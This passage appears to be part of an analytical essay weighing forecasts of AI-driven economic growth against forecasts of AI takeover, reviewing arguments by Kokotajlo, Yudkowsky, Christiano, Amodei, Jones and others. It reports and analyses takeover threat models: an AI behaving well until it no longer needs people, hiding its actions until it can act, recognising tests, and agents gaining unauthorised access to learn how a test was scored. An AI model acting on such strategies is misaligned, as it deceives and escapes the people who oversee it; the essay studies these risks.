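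The dispute therefore depends on how small and crude a self-sufficient industry can be, and nobody has yet built one. The requirement resembles the condition for explosive growth, but the list of essential tasks is much shorter. People who expect robots to remain clumsy for decades have a reason to think that an AI will not soon be able to do without humans. They have less reason to rule out a takeover that works through people, or a massacre by someone who does not care what happens afterwards.

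An AI could also wait for growth before trying to take over. It might behave well while helping people build robots and automated factories, and turn against people only when it no longer needed them.

### Could takeover come before visible growth?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the order might be reversed. He was responding to people who used economic growth to define how soon and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, for example, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone who could profit from it used it. Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year.

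Kokotajlo thinks that people who want to prevent disaster should care about a different date, the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. This could come well before an AI is visibly in charge. Advances in AI would lead to both growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different skills and after different delays. Hacking and persuasion might be enough to bring about the point of no return, while growth might need robots and years of investment. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why both the skills and the delays should match.

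He also considers that the important skills might all arrive together. AI might then improve so quickly, from being of little use to being able to do almost everything, that a takeover could happen before anyone had time to deploy it across the economy. Growth would be a poor warning sign in this case too. He claims only that takeover could easily come first, not that it probably will.

In another essay from 2020, Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for a small group taking over a much larger society. No economic boom preceded the conquests. But the conquerors had many local allies and brought diseases that killed much of the population, so the conquests do not show that cleverness alone is enough for a takeover.

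A reader of *Against GDP as a metric* on the EA Forum suggested looking at the GDP of individual countries, because growth in one place can disappear in a world average. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, but thought most of his points still held.

A more serious objection comes from Christiano's view that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. Companies would already be using the weaker AI wherever it made money. An AI able to outmanoeuvre governments would have predecessors good enough to run businesses, and their effects should be visible in the economy.

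AI use can still be very profitable without changing GDP much. In talks, Jones treats $100 billion as about a third of 1 percent of US GDP. If AI companies added $300 billion to the economy in a single year, an enormous boom for one industry, growth would rise by only about one percentage point. Governments may also keep AI out of parts of the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that very strong AI might exist without making everybody rich if governments prevent it from transforming housing or medicine. Requiring permission would slow growth, but an AI that broke the law would act without it.

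The past year supports the modest version of Kokotajlo's argument. AI found a weakness in HAWK and helped to speed up AI research at Anthropic, while the Federal Reserve's economists found only a small effect on overall productivity growth. GDP has therefore been a poor guide to what AI can do. It is still unclear whether AI could take over while GDP looked normal, because a takeover may need physical abilities that would also raise output. Investment in data centres, the revenue of AI companies and direct tests of AI's abilities would give earlier warning than GDP.

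### Losing control through growth itself

In the sudden takeovers discussed so far, an AI has to overcome people's resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a route with no resistance to overcome, because people hand over control gradually, in steps that are each useful. This route requires neither a hostile AI nor a single breakthrough.

The argument starts from the premise that governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because they need them. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, these institutions have less reason to care what ordinary people want. These changes can reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to influence the laws that protect workers.

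The tasks that hold growth back also give people leverage. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the people who do the last essential tasks that machines can't do eventually earn almost all income. They could also stop production by refusing to work. Once machines can do these tasks too, growth can explode, but people lose both the income and the ability to stop production.

People's bargaining power might grow for years, leading them to conclude that the danger was imaginary, and then fall quickly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Their work includes many tasks besides reading scans. Jones suggests that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages, whereas automating all of them, as driverless cars may do with Uber drivers' work, lowers wages.

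Not every bottleneck gives people control over AI. Jones expects people to keep paying to watch human footballers, even if robots play better. That would give footballers an income, but they could not shut down a data centre by going on strike. To keep control, people would need to remain necessary for things that AI systems and their owners cannot do without.

People can also lose the ability to earn a living without losing power. Retired people do not work, but politicians pay close attention to them because they vote. Jones argues that a world where AI replaced most jobs would be extremely rich, that rich countries already redistribute income, and that sharing the gains would be more a political problem than an economic one. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of poverty but a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that the political system would stay responsive to people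 it no longer depended on.

People could also keep some bottlenecks on purpose. Jones suggests that they might insist that a human run every company or check an AI's decisions. That would preserve some control but slow growth. But a manager who has to approve a thousand decisions a day will soon approve them without reading them. Companies and countries that dropped the requirement would also gain an advantage over those that kept it. Jones describes a similar problem among AI companies, each of which may prefer that everyone slow down but expects the others to race ahead if it stops alone.

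*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring down governments and angry voters could block data centres. Such a backlash might stop the process, but only if it happened while people still had enough leverage.

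If AI can take over gradually, rapid economic growth is evidence that such a takeover is under way. Anyone who expects weak links to keep growth close to 2 percent for decades should also expect this kind of takeover to be slow, because people would still be doing essential work. That forecast is much less informative about the risk of an attack on a bank or a sudden seizure of power.

The table compares the four outcomes. Permission means agreement from the people affected or from those in charge, and physical capacity means energy, equipment and labour.

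| Outcome | Permission | Reliability | Physical capacity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | Regulators, firms and customers must agree at many points | High, because most work has to be right every day | Very large, across most of the economy | Years or decades, set by the slowest essential tasks |
| Serious damage | None | Low if the attacker can try again unnoticed, since one success may be enough | Little for a computer attack, a laboratory for an engineered disease | Possibly hours for a known flaw, longer for laboratory work |
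| Sudden takeover | None, although the AI may need people it has deceived or threatened | High, both while hiding and while holding power | Enough to keep computers running and put down resistance, using people or robots | Perhaps short for the seizure, but control must then last |
| Gradual takeover | People give it step by step | High enough that people prefer to rely on AI | Very large, but people pay for it because it is profitable | Probably years or decades, alongside growth |

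## Do writers treat benefit and risk consistently?

Rapid growth and a sudden takeover need different things, so someone can forecast slow growth and still fear a takeover without contradiction. A critic who accuses a writer of inconsistency has to show that four things are true:

1. The writer holds that a bottleneck limits one outcome.
2. The other outcome needs the same scarce thing, in a similar amount and by a similar date.
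3. The writer forecasts the other outcome as if the bottleneck did not exist.
4. The writer has no good reason for the difference.

A writer who predicts slow growth because people will need decades to build enough robots is inconsistent if they also predict that AI will conquer the world in 2030 with an army of robots. There is no such inconsistency if the writer expects the AI to bribe human soldiers instead, because that takeover does not need the robots. Critics can easily get this wrong by noticing that both forecasts involve "regulation" or "hardware" without asking how much of it each outcome requires.

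If a charge of inconsistency succeeds, the writer has to change one of the two forecasts, but it can be either one. The writer in the example could decide that robots will be quick to build, or that the takeover will come later.

### Reasons for different treatment

Growth and takeover may have different requirements. For example, growth may depend on care homes, which an AI seeking power could ignore. Regulation can also slow growth more than takeover, because an AI that breaks the law does not wait for approval, but breaking the law would not let it avoid physical limits.

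The forecasts of benefit and risk may cover different periods. Someone can consistently believe that growth will stay below 5 percent until 2035 and that AI will probably take over this century, because a bottleneck could last ten years without lasting seventy.

Finally, an unlikely scenario can matter a great deal for risk while barely affecting a central forecast of growth. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that weak links will keep constraining AI, with growth of 2.5 percent and no takeover. In the other 5 percent of cases, AI breaks through every bottleneck, growth reaches 30 percent, and there is a 40 percent chance of takeover. The same beliefs then give a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent and a 2 percent risk of takeover.

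This defence works for a median but not for an average, which would be growth of about 3.9 percent. By similar reasoning, someone who acts on a small chance of disaster should also count the small chance of enormous gains. The two chances need not have equal weight, though, because people can often get a missed benefit later but cannot undo a permanent loss of control.

### One answer for both outcomes

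Some writers avoid the charge of inconsistency by giving the same answer for benefits and risks. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products as separate stages, and argue that faster invention does little to speed up the other two. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners had rearranged them around production lines. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

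Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this delay applies to risks too: "We see both benefits and risks as arising primarily from AI deployment". Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that dangerously misunderstands its orders should therefore fail long before anyone gives it much power.

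This is consistent, but it may treat the outcomes as more alike than they are. Growth requires people to adopt AI, whereas an AI could take power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained unauthorised access at Hugging Face. A system might also pass the early tests because it recognises that they are tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested in some of the company's pre-release evaluations.

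Narayanan and Kapoor have answers to this. They want several layers of defence outside the model, including monitoring, strict limits on access and automatic shutdowns, and they expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses first. They consider deception an engineering problem. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is right, it would be much harder for an AI to get round human institutions. They therefore argue for the premise that slow adoption also limits takeover, but the premise depends on defences working and on AI's abilities levelling off in areas where nobody knows the limit.

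In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, disputes both halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It argues that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a complicated hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without their institutions' involvement. It cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

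The point about aggressive adopters is stronger for risk than for growth. One reckless company may be enough to release a dangerous system, but a country's GDP also depends on its most cautious hospitals and builders. The AI Futures Project agrees that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories. A reader could therefore accept its reply and still expect both slow growth and a high risk of takeover.

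The two sides also disagree about small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome and do not put probabilities on the alternatives. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI were certainly safe. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously, although nobody knows whether AI will cause that either.

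This last objection is a fair test of consistency. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that earlier technologies disrupted societies many times but never took them over, so only disruption has precedents. That would justify giving the two risks different probabilities, but not ignoring one of them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, disputes a different step. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly met this objection in November 2025, when they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of shared views in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about when such systems will arrive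 and how capable they can become.

The AI Futures Project also treats both outcomes the same way, but it expects both to come fast. Its central premise is that AI will soon improve itself until it can overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. In the AI 2027 ending where AI takes over, people and AI first build a large robot economy, and the AI kills people in 2030, when it no longer needs them. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued in 2020 that takeover could easily come before visible growth, but this scenario does not rely on that.

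One of the group's arguments for its premise is that teenagers can learn to drive in a few months, so the 20 years engineers have spent on driverless cars do not show a limit on how fast learning can happen. A commenter objected that people may already have the necessary skills before their first lesson, and that an AI would have to acquire those too. The objection matters for both growth and takeover, because each depends on overcoming a bottleneck in physical skill in the group's scenario.

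In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. Their position remains consistent, but they will be wrong about both the benefits and the danger if self-improvement runs into a lasting bottleneck.

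### Regulation that stops a company but not an AI

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Christiano's view that AI would transform the economy over several years before it became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI suddenly took over and killed everyone.

His main reason was regulation. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the years of delay come from getting permission to sell it, which better AI would not speed up much. Governments also restrict housebuilding and immigration, although allowing more of either could make their countries much richer. A hostile AI, by contrast, would go ahead "without FDA approval" (the FDA is the American drug regulator). In one of his examples, a company ends the world with technology that could also have produced a true self-driving car, but regulators would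 have taken a few more years to approve the car.

Permission therefore accounts for most of the difference, and Yudkowsky argues for it with examples. When Christiano summarised this as the reason they disagreed about profits, Yudkowsky added that the dangerous AI might also be the first to cross some threshold. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A quantity multiplied by 0.999 each round shrinks to almost nothing after 10,000 rounds, while one multiplied by 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, an AI just above the threshold might be unstoppable even if one just below it might have little economic effect.

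He also thought that a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait, because people would still catch it, but if it could hide everything, it would have a reason to act.

Christiano applied his view about slightly worse predecessors to self-improvement too. He expected that before anyone built an AI that could improve itself enormously in a day, somebody would have built one that could do it in a month. He also doubted that every country would block new factories, solar panels and robots.

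The researcher Carl Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and there was almost no regulation of how people wrote it. Warehouses, restaurants, shops and finance were also large opportunities. Even in medicine and law, one licensed professional could pass on an AI's advice to far more clients. Shulman thought that very capable chatbots could more than double GDP, even with strong effects from Baumol's cost disease.

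Shulman's list is good evidence that regulation alone would not hold growth down, but doubling GDP is still hard if tasks cannot easily replace one another. AI would have to make half of the economy's tasks free to double output if σ is 0.5, and about 80 percent of them if σ is 0.3, according to the formula for free software. These shares would be smaller if the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks. Yudkowsky similarly argued that Amazon could not ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouse costs had fallen tenfold.

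Yudkowsky replied to the whole list that the same optimistic reasoning would have predicted vaccine factories being built around the world in early 2020. Shulman answered that drugs are among the most heavily regulated products, and that past growth figures already include the effects of a normal amount of human folly. Shulman's answer seems right, because regulation has not stopped past technologies from raising output. Yudkowsky needs to explain why it would prevent nearly all the gains from a much more powerful one.

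His forecast of slow growth could be wrong without making takeover less likely. He said he would not rule out 10 percent growth before the end, though such growth would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. He also imagined an AI that doubled the world economy through political persuasion, and thought a later AI would still kill everyone.

These debates offer less support for the physical side of the takeover. An AI that doesn't need permission could ignore a planning office, but that doesn't explain how it would manage without factories. Yudkowsky assumes that an AI could quickly build the tiny machines he has imagined it designing. He could reply, as he did to Christiano, that his view does not depend on any particular scenario. But every scenario needs some physical means, so anyone who expects slow robots and laboratories to delay AI's benefits also has a reason to doubt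 that a takeover would be as fast as he thinks.

Events since 2021 have not settled the dispute. Companies have enormously increased their investment in AI, which fits Christiano's picture better. Overall productivity has changed little so far, which fits Yudkowsky's, although Christiano can reply that it is still early.

### Limits on intelligence and ways around them

Amodei expects both enormous benefits and serious danger. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he described what would happen if everything went well after "powerful AI" arrived, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. But he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and listed five things that would limit it. Marginal Revolution, the economics blog run by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok,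 quoted his introduction to this idea in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

He applies the limits in his prediction for biology. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks talented researchers could make them ten times as often, because many could have come years earlier and do not depend on one another. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many experiments and machines would have to work the first time.

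Over a longer period, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of the limits. AI might develop cell experiments that replace animal tests, or help improve the system for running clinical trials. He therefore treats most bottlenecks as delays and only physical laws as absolute.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts from the same definition of powerful AI and imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027. He writes that they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. The table applies his 2024 list to that claim. The middle column gives his own examples, and the last column extends the list to takeover.

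| Limit | How it slows medicine | How it would affect a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow, and human studies can take years | It would slow robot-building and new weapons, but much less so hacking or persuasion |
| Lack of data | Biological measurements are noisy and incomplete | An AI could not practise a takeover and would have few precedents to learn from |
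| Complexity | The body's chemistry is hard to change in a predictable way | The reactions of governments and armies would be hard to predict |
| Constraints from people | Drugs need trials and approval | A hostile AI could ignore the rules, but people would resist it |
| Physical laws | No amount of intelligence removes them | The same laws would apply |

In 2024, Amodei stated the main difference between benefit and risk, and it is a good reason to treat them differently. He wrote that an aligned AI would respect laws and avoid harming people, but "if we have an unaligned AI, we're back to talking about risks". Constraints from people therefore limit the benefits more than the danger.

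He says less about the other four limits when discussing takeover. He thinks the best objection is that the AI would have no body. He answers that it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics or build its own robots, and that people already do plenty of work for others they have never met. These are plausible ways to begin. But the doubt that led him to reject 100 years of biology progress in one year also applies to a rapid takeover, which would likewise require many new things to work the first time.

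Amodei could reply that he gave no date for the takeover, so his AI might have years to find ways around the limits, as it does in medicine. He could also say that seizing power needs fewer new discoveries than curing most diseases. Either answer would make the two essays consistent, and would also mean that a takeover within days of the AI's arrival is much less likely than one after several years.

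Amodei thinks new medicines will take years, yet he worries that AI could soon help a disturbed loner kill millions with a biological weapon. He argues that people have been protected because those with the skill to release a plague usually don't want to, and that AI could give an expert's skill to someone who does. Giving a beginner existing knowledge takes far less time than discovering a new cure, although the beginner would still have to do the laboratory work.

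Amodei is also fairly careful about the probability of takeover. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power and says misalignment is not even probable from first principles. He thinks a real chance is enough to justify Anthropic's costs and some legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises parts of the essay but finds it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

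### Paying to avoid a one percent risk

Charles Jones forecasts modest growth for decades but argues for large spending on AI safety. He supports that spending with his claim that weak links may speed up the risks and with a simple calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when deciding, for example, whether to make a road safer. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, people should be willing to pay about $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

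Money may not remove the whole risk, so Jones also builds a model in which the effect of spending is uncertain. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if people place no value on future generations. The table extends the simple calculation to show the most that people should pay each year for 20 years, using GDP of $86,000 per person.

| Risk of death from AI over 20 years | If spending removes all of it | If it removes a fifth | If it removes a hundredth |
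|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% of GDP | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 29% | 6% | 0.3% |

This calculation does not use the growth forecast. A small probability of death is enough to support the conclusion, so Jones can expect slow growth and still recommend spending heavily on safety. The conclusion depends more on whether the spending works. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, a large budget could do very little to reduce the risk.

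Jones argues for the value of avoiding the risk, but he takes the size of the risk largely from other people's opinions. Many of the experts who give high figures also expect AI to advance much faster than it does in his slow simulation. Someone who uses their risk estimates but rejects their forecasts of progress should adjust the estimates. For example, if an expert puts the risk at 5 percent with rapid progress and zero without it, and Jones thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, he should use 1 percent.

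That is enough for his purposes. He could also point out that he expects reality to fall between his slow and fast simulations, and that a virus designed with AI would not require rapid progress in the rest of the economy. His two positions are compatible, but his growth model does not produce the 1 percent figure.

### Doubting takeover for other reasons

The investor Marc Andreessen seems to hold the opposite combination of views. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he predicted that AI would make productivity grow dramatically faster and give every child a patient tutor. He called the fear that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it did not evolve to struggle for survival.

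Andreessen expects AI to transform the whole economy but not to take it over, because he thinks an AI has no wish to take over. A critic might object that a technology able to do the first should also be able to do the second. He would answer that the ability doesn't matter without the wish, so his argument doesn't need a bottleneck to stop the AI.

Andreessen asserts this premise more than he argues for it. An AI can pursue a goal in a harmful way without being alive or hating anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how a test was scored. Andreessen could reply that people had given them the test and that the failure was one of human control. But then the question is whether people can keep control, and his point about evolution does not answer that. He did accept that criminals and hostile governments could misuse AI, and he wanted defenders to use it against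 them.

The charge of inconsistency fits another pair of his claims better. In March 2023 he argued in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* that regulation already makes AI illegal in most of the economy, and that health care, education and housing would keep getting more expensive and take up a growing share of spending. If rules in those sectors prevent AI from replacing workers, they should also prevent much of the growth and better schooling that he predicted three months later. He could answer that the June essay described what AI would do if governments allowed it, since he was urging them not to restrict it. In that case, the essay does not show that people should expect those gains under present laws.

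Tyler Cowen doubts both explosive growth and arguments for doom. In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that people would be the main bottleneck and guessed that AI might add half a percentage point to annual growth. After 40 years, that would make a country about 22 percent richer than otherwise. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI's model o3 was already AGI, but that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

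In a March 2023 post called *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued against the doom arguments mostly on the grounds that prediction has limits. Nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen their effects, and he thought people were in the same position with AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism" and regarded existential risk as a distant possibility, like every other specific future.

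Cowen is more willing to give a number for growth than for doom. This is partly reasonable, because economists have two centuries of data on growth and none on AI takeovers. But if nobody can foresee what AI will do, that should lower confidence in safety as much as confidence in disaster, and widen the range around his growth forecast. He could reply that his forecast of half a percentage point was only a best guess, and that he would change his mind about doom if someone produced a convincing formal model.

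Cowen does not always side with precedent. In a March 2020 column, he described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" projected the growth in infections forward, while "base-raters" relied on how rarely the world changes quickly. He was unsure who was right but said he was growing more concerned. The AI Futures Project uses the column against Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the virus as an example of a danger that people dismissed because it still depended on unproven assumptions. Cowen could fairly say that infections were already doubling when he wrote the column, and that there were past pandemics to compare the outbreak with. For AI, the closest equivalent is the rapid growth in what the systems can do, and people still disagree about what that growth will lead to.
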